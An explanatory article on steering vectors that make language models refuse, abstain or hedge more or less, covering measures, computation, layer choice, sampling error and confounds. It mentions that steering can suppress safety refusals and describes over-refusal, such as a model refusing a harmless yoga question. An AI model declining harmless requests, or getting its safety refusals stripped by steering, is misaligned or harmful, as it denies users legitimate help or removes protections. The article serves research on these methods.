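# Steering vectors for refusal and cautious phrasing in language models

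## What are refusal, abstention, hedging and steering in a language model?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a text. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations while the model is writing, to change its output. This requires access to the model's activations, so most of the research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

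Researchers have steered models toward particular topics, moods and attitudes. Steering for caution has the narrower aim of making a model more or less likely to refuse a request, say it has no answer, or qualify the answer it gives.

### Refusal, abstention and hedging

A refusal declines a request on safety or policy grounds. For example, a user asks for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door, and the model replies "I can't help with that." An abstention withholds an answer because the model lacks the knowledge or the question is unclear. If a user asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, the model abstains by replying "I don't know of a novel with that title." A hedge is wording that marks an answer as uncertain without withholding it, as in "It probably came out in 1813, though I'm not certain." *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) compares "You might have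 misunderstood this paragraph" with "I am sure that you misunderstood this paragraph", which make the same claim with different degrees of certainty.

A model can be too cautious. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, and over-abstention is abstaining on a question the model could have answered.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for everything from "I don't know" to safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls both kinds "refusal". Papers differ even more on how to treat hedges. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test built from 20 datasets, counts caveats and expressions of uncertainty as abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on physics questions about videos,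 counts a model that is "not entirely sure" but still commits to "left" as having answered. The same reply can therefore raise a model's abstention score on one benchmark but not on another, so comparing two papers' rates requires checking how each paper counts.

Some replies are hard to classify. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's abstentions open with a phrase about its "knowledge cutoff in 2023". This sounds like the start of a hedge, but the model then withholds the answer.

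A hedge is only a weak sign that a model should have withheld its answer. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, against 40.2% for unhedged ones. But how confident the wording sounded was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a question left out who or what it was about, only 27 of 471 attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

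### Three causes of declining

According to Wen and colleagues, a model declines to answer because the query is unclear or unanswerable, the model lacks the knowledge, or answering would conflict with human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates each cause with a pair of prompts that differ only in the relevant part.

| Cause | The model should decline | The model should answer | Name for declining |
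|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear query | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? | Abstention |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? | Abstention |
| Conflict with human values | A tutorial on picking a front-door lock | A tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan | Refusal |

In the survey's formal definition of abstention, a system gives each query and response three scores between 0 and 1, for answerability, the model's confidence and fit with human values. The system declines outright if any score is 0 and answers in full if all are 1. For any other combination of scores, the designer picks a rule, such as a weighted average or a threshold, and the system may partly answer and partly decline.

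The causes are easy to confuse if you see only the model's reply. Son and colleagues build prompts on shared templates, one of which asks how to find a certain person's phone number. The model cannot know the number if the person is fictional, and it should not help if the person is real and private, but the two replies may read almost identically.

The boundaries are also less clear than they look in a table. Kirichenko and colleagues divide their unanswerable questions into six overlapping scenarios: no known answer, a false premise, information outdated since training, a matter of opinion, missing context, and unclear intent. Most of these fall under the first two causes. Wen and colleagues, however, use "human values" to cover more than safety. Their category includes requests for the model's personal opinions and questions that treat the model as a person, such as "Can you promise to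 keep my secrets?"

### Measures of behaviour

Four numbers describe most of what a steering experiment does to abstention:

- **Abstention rate:** of the questions that call for abstention, the share on which the model abstains.
- **Over-abstention rate:** of the questions that the model should answer, the share on which it abstains anyway.
- **Coverage:** of all questions, the share that the model answers.
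- **Accuracy among answered questions:** of the answers the model gives, the share that are correct.

The names are not standard. Kirichenko and colleagues call the first measure abstention recall. In the survey, "abstention rate" means the share of all questions on which a model abstains, which is one minus coverage.

In this invented example, three models get the same ten questions. Six have plain answers: the capital of Portugal, the chemical symbol for tin, the year the Berlin Wall fell, the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the number of sides of a heptagon, and the longest river in France. The other four cannot be answered as asked: the authors of two novels that do not exist, the winner of the 2090 World Cup, and the start time of "the meeting".

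| Model | Abstention rate | Over-abstention rate | Coverage | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 4/4 | 6/6 | 0/10 | undefined |
| Never abstains | 0/4 | 0/6 | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Abstains selectively | 3/4 | 1/6 | 6/10 | 4/6 |

A model that always abstains has a perfect abstention rate but is useless, because it declines even easy questions such as what the capital of Portugal is. This problem shows up in its over-abstention rate and coverage.

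The last column can also mislead, though less obviously. The selective model has higher accuracy than the model that never abstains, 67% against 50%, but gives four correct answers rather than five. Withholding answers can raise accuracy among the rest even when some of the withheld answers were right. One combined measure in the survey, effective reliability, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions. The two extreme models score 0 on this measure, and the selective one scores 0.2. Wen and colleagues still recommend reporting several measures together, because no single one captures everything.

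All of these numbers also depend on how abstentions are identified. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", a method that can miss whether the rest of the reply makes sense. Kirichenko and colleagues used a second language model, which classified 88% of a hand-labelled sample correctly. That is accurate enough to detect a large shift, but a difference of a few percentage points between two conditions may be due to classification errors.

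Making models larger or training them to reason did not reliably improve abstention, at least in the models of 2024 and 2025. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 of these models and found abstention rates ranging from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a set of medical questions. The average barely changed between the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Additional training for step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average.

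### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

To see where steering acts, one has to follow a question through the model. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network (the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) processes each token's list separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

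next x = x + attention output + MLP output

Here x is the list for one token. Each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it, so the list works like a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

Qwen3-4B, the model that Itai and colleagues mainly study, has 36 layers and represents each token with 2,560 numbers. A 20-token question therefore has 51,200 numbers, which each layer updates.

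A list of 2,560 numbers is also a point in a space with 2,560 dimensions, and changing the numbers in fixed proportions moves the point in a straight line. According to the linear representation hypothesis, some properties of a text correspond to directions in this space. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) lists proposed examples including sentiment, language, truthfulness and political ideology. The idea goes back to older work on word vectors, which could solve analogies with simple arithmetic on the lists for individual words. If a property lies along a direction, a researcher can try to detect it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, or change it by moving the activations along that direction.

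Researchers do not yet know how far the hypothesis holds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) states that it is unclear precisely why steering works. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) states that the effect of a straight push is harder to predict when a property does not follow a straight line. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) still treats concepts as directions but does not assume that different concepts lie at right angles to each other. It uses this to explain why the same push succeeds on one input and fails on another.

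Steering may work in practice even if the hypothesis is not exactly true. *From Weights to Activations* argues that steering needs only some place in the model where an addition has predictable effects. If so, a successful steering experiment is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks.

### The steering operation

Steering replaces the residual stream x at a chosen layer with

x' = x + m·r

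where r is the direction and m, the steering strength, is an ordinary number. Researchers usually obtain r by comparing average activations on two groups of examples. The later layers then carry on from x' as though the earlier layers had produced it. The model's parameters do not change, so the effect ends when the addition does.

For an example with three numbers per token, let x = (2, 1, 0) and r = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. With m = 5, x' is (2, 4, 4), which is five units from x in the direction of r. With m = −5, x' is (2, −2, −4), which is five units from x in the opposite direction. The first number stays at 2 in both cases because the first number in r is 0.

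If r points toward abstention, a positive m should make the model abstain more and a negative m less. Itai and colleagues give the example of the question "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?", which does not identify a bill. Without steering, Qwen3-4B gave the wrong answer, 1940, and expressed no doubt. Adding a direction for unclear queries at layer 19 with m = 16 changed the response to a question about which bill the user meant. Subtraction at some layers made the model abstain less often on unclear questions and on questions about things that do not exist. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, abstaining less often can mean giving more made-up answers.

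The size of m is hard to interpret without knowing how r is scaled and which model is being steered. Itai and colleagues scale r to length 1, so their m is the length of the push, while other work multiplies the unscaled difference between the averages. The unscaled differences in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were about a tenth as long as those in Qwen3-4B, and the team used smaller values of m for it. A push that is too strong breaks the text. At strengths of 32 in either direction, more than 10% of Qwen3-4B's responses broke down, for instance by repeating endlessly.

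Adding a vector r of the right size might change a model's behaviour whatever the direction of r, so a careful study includes a random-direction control, which repeats the intervention with a random r. Itai and colleagues ran this control once and found no systematic change in either the abstention rate or the over-abstention rate.

### History

Before 2023, researchers mostly found steering vectors by numerical optimisation, running a new search for each one. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that subtraction could be enough. Their method, activation addition, takes the activations for one prompt, such as "Love", and subtracts those for another, such as "Hate". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer brought the subject into over 90% of completions from GPT-2-XL, an older model, compared with about 2% without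 it. However, a single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Refusal was one of their seven target behaviours, and adding its vector raised the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the refusing option in multiple-choice questions from 0.78 to 0.86. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied safety refusal in 13 open chat models and argued that a single direction controls it in each. Adding that direction made Gemma 7B refuse a request for the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Steering can also suppress safety refusals. Research then extended to other kinds of caution, and *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treated the uncertainty in a model's wording as a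 direction of its own. In 2026, Son and colleagues compared missing knowledge with safety as grounds for declining, and Itai and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of the three causes, though only in two small models and only in English.

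## How is a steering direction computed from contrasting examples?

The usual method requires no training. A researcher runs the model on a cautious set and a baseline set of examples, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the baseline average from the cautious one. The result is the mean-difference direction. For each cause of declining, Itai and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Choose the two sets. They used 64 pairs of prompts per cause, each pairing a prompt the model should decline with one it should answer.
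2. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at the prompt's last token, at each layer.
3. At each layer, average the lists from the cautious prompts, then average those from the baseline prompts.
4. Subtract the baseline average from the cautious average.
5. Divide the difference by its length, so that the direction has length 1.
6. Add the direction at various layers and strengths while the model answers new prompts, and measure how often it abstains. They used 128 further pairs per cause.

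The computation is cheap. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on a single graphics processor to compute a vector for Llama 2.

Step 5 is optional, but skipping it makes directions hard to compare because the length of the raw difference varies between causes and layers. If a researcher skips it, a steering strength (coefficient) of 1 moves an activation by exactly the gap between the two averages.

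### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model represents each token with only two numbers. Three baseline prompts produce the activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, −1), and three cautious prompts produce (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline average | ((1 + 2 + 3)/3, (0 + 1 − 1)/3) | (2, 0) |
| Cautious average | ((2 + 3 + 4)/3, (3 + 4 + 5)/3) | (3, 4) |
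| Difference | (3 − 2, 4 − 0) | (1, 4) |
| Length | √(1² + 4²) | 4.12 |
| Unit direction | (1/4.12, 4/4.12) | (0.24, 0.97) |

Steering the baseline point (2, 1) with m = 2 moves it to about (2.5, 2.9), and m = 4.12 moves it to (3, 5). It ends one unit above the cautious average of (3, 4) because it started one unit above the baseline average and steering moves every point by the same amount. With m = 4.12, the three baseline points move to (2, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 3). Their average now equals the cautious average, but their arrangement is unchanged, and any of them would match a real cautious point only by chance.

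Many papers describe the direction as the average of the differences within pairs. For N pairs, with cautious activations aᵢ and baseline activations bᵢ, this gives the same vector:

(1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ − (1/N) Σ bᵢ

Pairing the points above in the order listed gives the differences (1, 3), (1, 3) and (1, 6), which average to (1, 4). Pairing (1, 0) with (4, 5), (2, 1) with (2, 3), and (3, −1) with (3, 4) gives (3, 5), (0, 2) and (0, 5), which also average to (1, 4). As Braun (2026) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the average difference does not depend on how the points are paired.

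Pairs are still useful when choosing the examples. If both prompts in a pair ask who wrote a novel, the model's representations of novels and authorship add equally to both averages and cancel in the subtraction. When pairs aren't available, researchers can compare unpaired sets. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction for expressing uncertainty in models that write out long chains of reasoning. They had GPT-4o label the passages expressing certainty or uncertainty, averaged the activations in those passages, and subtracted the average over the full dataset.

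### Contrasting prompts or contrasting responses

Itai and colleagues contrast prompts, so they record the model's activations after it reads a question and before it writes anything. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) does the same with about 50 pairs per behaviour. Each pair uses one template, with the behaviour expressed in one version and suppressed in the other.

The alternative is to keep the question fixed and contrast two responses to it. Panickssery and colleagues took multiple-choice questions and appended the letter of either the refusing option or the other one. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses whole replies. For refusals outside the safety setting, it pairs each query with a refusing reply and with an affirmative one, and a second language model checks that the replies are of the intended kind. *Does Steering Break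 Your Model?* (2026) also generates both members of a pair from one instruction, for concepts in general.

Researchers can contrast either prompts or responses. A contrast between prompts can only find a direction if the model represents the difference between them, such as whether a novel is real or invented. Researchers also label the prompts by what the model should do, so a prompt about an invented novel belongs to the cautious set even if the model would have made up an author. A contrast between responses avoids this problem because the refusal is in the text. But a researcher has supplied that text, and it may be a refusal the model would never have produced. Refusing and affirmative replies also differ in wording and often in length, and these differences can affect the direction too.

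The choice of token position matters because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The questions "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" and "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" are the same up to the token "novel", so their activations there are identical and the difference is zero. The activations can differ only from the title onward. Researchers therefore usually use the activations at the last token. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains that attention has brought in information from all the earlier tokens at that position.

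In multiple-choice responses, the last token is the answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations at this token always separated by whether the letter was A or B. In the refusal data for Llama 2 7B Chat, a separation between refusing and non-refusing answers also appeared suddenly at layer 10. If the refusing option were always A, the average difference would mix the effect of the letter with the effect of refusal.

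Long responses offer more choice of which tokens to use. Venhoff and colleagues used the token just before an uncertain passage together with the passage itself, up to ten tokens. The model predicts the passage's first word at the preceding token, so this choice covers both the shift toward uncertainty and its expression.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of constructing the examples for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The methods differed in whether the prompt ended with an answer, began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or included five worked examples. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors for the same behaviour. Yet all seven methods shifted the model's answers the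 intended way on average, and none was clearly better than the others. A behaviour can evidently have several usable directions, some of them nearly at right angles.

Researchers can add the vector at token positions other than the one where they measured it. Panickssery and colleagues measured it at the answer letter but added it at every token after the user's prompt. The *Scaling laws* study added it at every token position.

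### Choosing the layer and the strength

Each layer has its own mean-difference direction, and some work far better than others. Itai and colleagues tried ten strengths between −32 and 32 at 35 of Qwen3-4B's layers, or 350 combinations for each direction. Adding the direction in early layers often garbled the text. The useful effects came from the middle layers, and strengths of 16 and −16 changed abstention the most while doing little damage to the text. The pattern was almost the same with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

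Middle layers also worked best in Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues found that the best layer was 13 or an adjacent one in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, found that performance rose up to about layer 13 and then fell. They also tried three other points inside a layer, such as the attention output before it joins the residual stream, but the residual stream tended to work best. Middle layers may work best because early layers still mostly represent individual tokens, while late ones increasingly represent the next word of output.

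Middle layers are not best for every concept, though. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studied 24 families of simple two-way concepts and found some that were present in the activations but could be steered only at late layers, such as layer 22 in a Gemma model. Whether steering worked depended on how closely the concept's direction lined up with the directions the model uses to score output words. A probe's success at detecting a concept at a layer is therefore weak evidence that steering will work there.

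Trying 350 combinations and reporting the best one usually overstates how well that combination would do on new questions, because each result is noisy. If a model abstains on half of 128 questions, the standard error of that rate is 4.4 percentage points. With 50 questions it is 7.1 points. Choosing the layer and strength on one set of held-out examples and measuring the effect on another avoids this bias. Im and Li chose among six strengths this way. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) set aside 10% of its evaluation prompts and looked for the strongest behaviour with the least damage to the model's ability to predict text, which led to layer 14 and a strength of 1.3 for refusal.

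Some studies choose the layer using the same examples on which they report results. Itai and colleagues plot abstention against steering strength at the layer with the largest effect on the same test pairs. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer using the 50 questions on which they then reported results. This probably matters little for their main conclusions. In Llama 2, adjacent layers gave similar results and the same layers were best for all seven behaviours, which would be surprising if the peak were due to chance. The exact size of an effect at the best layer is less reliable than these conclusions.

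Venhoff and colleagues avoided a full search over layers by using attribution patching. This method uses gradients, which describe how small changes in the activations alter the output, to estimate how much adding the vector at each layer would change the next-token predictions. For expressions of uncertainty, they chose layer 12 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model based on these estimates. The estimate counts any change in the predictions, so they still had to check on 50 unseen tasks that the vector could raise and lower expressed uncertainty.

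### Mean differences, principal components and classifiers

Besides averaging, researchers can get a direction from two groups of activations by computing the first principal component, which is the direction along which a set of points varies the most. They can compute it for the differences within pairs or for all the activations together. They can also train a classifier to separate the two groups and use its weights as the direction.

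Im and Li compare these methods in an idealised case where every cautious activation equals its baseline partner plus the same vector v*. Adding v* would then steer perfectly, because it would turn each baseline activation into its cautious partner.

- The average of the differences is exactly v*.
- The principal component of the differences does not exist, because the differences do not vary at all.
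- The principal component of the activations follows whatever varies most, which may be the topic of the questions. It can be nearly at right angles to v*.
- A classifier's weights may point roughly along v*, but their length need not match, because the classifier's task is to separate the groups and not to measure the distance between them.

Real differences are not constant, and for that case Im and Li prove a more general theorem. They ask which single vector v, added to every baseline activation, brings it closest to its cautious partner on average, measured by squared distance. Write dᵢ for the difference within pair i and d̄ for the average difference. Then

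average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖dᵢ − d̄‖² + ‖d̄ − v‖²

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = d̄, so the mean difference minimizes the average squared error. In the two-dimensional example, the differences are (1, 3), (1, 3) and (1, 6), and their mean (1, 4) gives an average squared error of 2. The vector (1, 3) matches two of the three differences exactly, but its average squared error is 3.

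The principal component, unlike the mean difference, depends on how the points are paired. For these three differences it is (0, 1), since they vary only in the second number. If the same six points are paired in the other way described above, it becomes (0.71, 0.71). Its sign is also arbitrary, so the researcher must decide which direction along it represents caution.

The theorem is narrower than it may sound. It concerns distances between activations, and a vector that brings activations close together need not be the one that changes behaviour the most. That takes an experiment. Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with all four kinds of vector. For refusal, they measured the average probability of the refusing option in multiple-choice questions:

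| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the differences | 88% | 23% |
| Classifier weights | 79% | 49% |
| Principal component of the differences | 64% | 63% |
| Principal component of the activations | 65% | 64% |

The principal components barely changed the model's behaviour. The mean difference also ranked first for the six other behaviours, in both directions. Its lead may be partly due to its length, because steering strengths only went up to 3 and the principal components had length 1, while the mean difference kept its natural length. Im and Li note that the classifier vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter.

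The results for free-form answers were also less clear. GPT-4 scored these answers from 1 to 10 for the target behaviour, and the classifier vector had a larger effect than the mean difference for three of the seven behaviours. The mean difference had the largest effect for refusal, but scores differed by only 0.4 points between adding and subtracting it. A vector can therefore greatly shift the probability of an answer letter while only slightly changing what the model writes.

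Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, removed the advantage of length by comparing directions at an equal side effect. They adjusted the strength of each until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They also tested the range between a classifier and the mean difference, using the formula

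w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (cautious average − baseline average), scaled to length 1

Here Σ is a matrix that describes how the activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher sets. A small λ gives a direction that separates the groups well. As λ grows, the variation within the groups has less effect on w, which approaches the mean-difference direction.

For the six points above, w is proportional to (λ, 2.5 + 4λ). At λ = 0 this is (0, 1), which ignores the first number. That is the right choice for a probe, because the first number doesn't help tell the groups apart once the second is known. But the cautious points also differ from the baseline points in the first number, so moving the baseline average four units along (0, 1) takes it to (2, 4), while the cautious average is (3, 4).

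Sadeghi and Becker found that, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for steering. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the plain mean difference, but that gain shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text for detection and steering. For "unknown", the tested concept closest to abstention, the best directions for detection and steering were less clearly different. The mean difference is therefore a reasonable default for abstention, though there is less evidence for it than for truthfulness.

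*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes more elaborate methods. Some discard inconsistent pairs before averaging, and others shrink unusually large differences so that a few examples cannot dominate. Researchers can also train a vector by optimisation, which can give stronger control but takes more computation, involves choosing more settings and makes the result harder to interpret.

### Sampling error

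Another 64 pairs of prompts would give a slightly different direction. How different depends on how much the pairs disagree. Let L be the length of the true average difference, and let s be the typical distance between a single pair's difference and that average. With N independent pairs, the typical error of the estimate is

error ≈ s/√N

so halving the error takes four times as many pairs. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of this error lies at right angles to the true direction. It turns the estimate away and also makes it longer:

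cosine similarity with the true direction ≈ 1/√(1 + s²/(N·L²))

Suppose that s² is ten times L², so that a single pair is mostly noise.

| Pairs | Error relative to L | Cosine similarity | Length relative to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 160 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

Well-matched pairs reduce s because whatever both prompts share cancels within each pair. The formula for the average stays the same, but fewer examples are enough. Near-copies of the same prompt do not help in this way because they are not independent.

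Braun measured this error for the same 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behaviour, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 for each size. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity between a subset's vector and the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These similarities are somewhat inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Braun and colleagues report that vectors from 5 to 30 examples vary widely, while those from 200 to 500 are nearly identical, with similarities above 0.99.

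Many studies of refusal and abstention use fewer pairs. Itai and colleagues justify their 64 pairs by citing earlier work in which Stolfo and colleagues found effective directions with 20 pairs and Arditi and colleagues did so with 128. The refusal study with whole replies uses 200. Small sets can be enough for steering, since an estimate with a similarity of 0.9 to the true direction keeps 90% of its length along that direction. They are a weaker basis for claims about the direction itself, such as whether two causes of abstention share one, because noise in both estimates lowers the similarity between them even if the true directions are identical.

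The best steering coefficient also depends on the number of examples. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the number of examples for several behaviours and tried coefficients from 1 to 10. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the coefficient rose. With more examples, the raw difference between the averages became shorter, yet steering improved. As the table above shows, this can happen because the lost length is mostly noise, which increases the change to the model's activations without increasing the intended effect. A coefficient tuned for a vector from 20 examples may therefore be wrong for one from 200.

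Adding more examples cannot remove a consistent difference between the two contrasting groups, such as the differences in topic, style or length that *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns about. It also does not determine how much weight "I don't know" examples should get in the average.

### Differences between inputs

Even a precisely estimated direction can fail on individual inputs. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from 250 examples, enough to make sampling error small, and tested each vector on 500 others. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's scores for the answer that showed the behaviour and the one that did not, with and without steering. Steering moved this gap the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. Such a shift does not always change the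 model's answer, but a vector that moves the gap the wrong way on half of the questions offers little control over any one answer.

Behaviours were easier to steer when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions. They were also easier to steer when the two groups of examples overlapped little along the steering direction, with a gap between their averages that was large compared with the spread within each group. For the hardest behaviours, some pairs' differences were nearly at right angles to the average difference. Braun later found that vectors for easily steered behaviours also stabilised with fewer examples. Pair agreement and group overlap can be checked with little compute before any steering, and a direction that still changes substantially at 100 pairs suggests that the behaviour may be hard to steer. The evidence comes from a single older model and multiple-choice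 questions, so it is uncertain how well these checks predict abstention in free text.

Averages can also hide harm to inputs that needed no steering. In Im and Li's tests, adding the mean difference for refusal lowered the probability of the refusing option by 34 percentage points on questions where the model already preferred it. That option's average probability over all questions was still 88% after steering. If both figures come from the same steering strength, the unsteered model preferred refusal on at most about 37% of the questions, and the gains came from the rest. Im and Li attribute the drop to the vector describing a move from the baseline group to the cautious group. An activation already in the cautious group gets the same push, which can carry it past the region the examples covered.

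## What besides caution can enter the direction?

Subtracting one average from the other removes what the two sets of examples share on average but keeps every average difference, including those unrelated to caution. If the cautious examples ask about medicine more often than the baseline ones, the direction points partly toward medicine. Differences in length, writing style, or how often the questions mention a recent year also enter the direction. These unintended differences are called confounds.

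In the two-dimensional example, the baseline average was (2, 0) and the cautious average was (3, 4). Suppose the first number represents topic, with higher values for medical questions, and the second represents caution. The difference, (1, 4), contains one unit of topic for every four of caution. Adding it makes the model more cautious but also moves its activations toward those for medical questions. If both sets had the same mix of topics, the difference would be (0, 4).

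The size of the topic part depends on how unbalanced the sets are and how strongly the model represents the topic. Let p be the share of medical questions in the cautious set and q their share in the baseline set. Let T be the average activation for medical questions minus the average for other questions. If topic and caution affect the activations independently, then

direction = caution part + (p − q)·T

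Suppose T = (10, 0). An imbalance of 10 percentage points then produces the direction (1, 4). If 90% of the cautious questions are medical but only 50% of the baseline ones are, the direction becomes (4, 4), which points as much toward medicine as toward caution. Scaled to length 1, this direction moves the activations only 0.71 units toward caution per unit of steering strength, so a confound can weaken the intended effect as well as add an unwanted one.

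### Topics, labels and dates

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measured how much a confound harms steering by deliberately adding one. The experiment used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, with examples sorted into five topics. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, and another of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from one topic. The direction from the unbalanced dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Its steering score, which combines concept expression, fluency and instruction following, was 0.306 out of 2, compared with 0.565 for the direction from the natural mix. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583, which suggests that the topic caused the drop.

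These figures come from directions computed by subtracting the average over all the concepts, whereas the usual method subtracts the average of one baseline set. The size of the loss may therefore differ for an ordinary abstention direction.

Removing a topic component this way requires knowing the topic, so the same paper also proposes a method that works without that knowledge. It keeps only the part of the direction that lies in dimensions where activations for the target concept vary more than those for other concepts. With the unbalanced data, this method kept 88% of its balanced-data score. However, it needs examples of several other concepts, which a study of abstention alone may not have.

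The direction can also capture which word the model is about to write. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small Llama model whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always chose "entailment", even when asked whether "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Alice is married to Alice". Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation for failures from the average for successes. But for contradictions, success meant writing "contradiction" and failure meant writing "entailment", so the vector mostly captured a preference for one word over the other.

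When Yuan and Vlachos steered the model only on problems that contained a contradiction, it got all of them right. But steering also made it find contradictions that were not there, which cut its accuracy on problems it could already solve from 99.6% to 40.4%. A vector from the first principal component lowered accuracy almost as much, which suggests that the examples were at fault, not the averaging.

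Contrasting "I don't know" replies with ordinary answers has the same weakness, because the cautious replies tend to begin with the same few words. Steering the model on questions it already answers correctly is a useful check here too, because a vector that promotes an opening phrase regardless of the question would raise the over-abstention rate.

Dates can enter the direction unintentionally. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, 488 of them about facts from after the model's training cutoff. The model abstained on 147 questions, all from this recent group. Nearly all the recent questions name a year, and a classifier given only the text could tell them from the older ones about 95% of the time.

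Of the model's 402 wrong answers, 246 (61%) were to recent questions. Comparing abstentions with wrong answers therefore gives p = 1 and q = 0.61 for recency, so the direction includes 39% of the average difference between recent and older questions. The model also gave wrong answers to 102 of 153 obscure older questions and abstained on none of the 153. Kazei concludes that the cutoff cue, rather than uncertainty as such, triggers this model's abstentions. A direction built from these abstentions may therefore reflect dates more than missing knowledge.

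### Matched templates

One remedy is to make the cautious and baseline questions as similar as possible. Itai and colleagues tested this by computing two directions for each cause of declining, one from matched pairs and one from cautious and baseline questions drawn separately from existing datasets. To make the matched pairs, they had the large language model Kimi-K3 replace one detail in an existing question, for instance swapping a real novel for an invented one. They then used automatic rules to remove badly formed pairs and had Kimi-K3 check the rest.

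| Cause | Matched pairs | Separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear query | Clear questions from AmbigQA, and the same questions made ambiguous | Ambiguous and clear questions from AmbigQA, on different subjects |
| Missing knowledge | Questions from Natural Questions, and the same questions about invented things | FictionalQA, about invented things, and Natural Questions |
| Conflict with human values | Harmful instructions from AdvBench, and the same templates with harmless tasks | AdvBench and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions |

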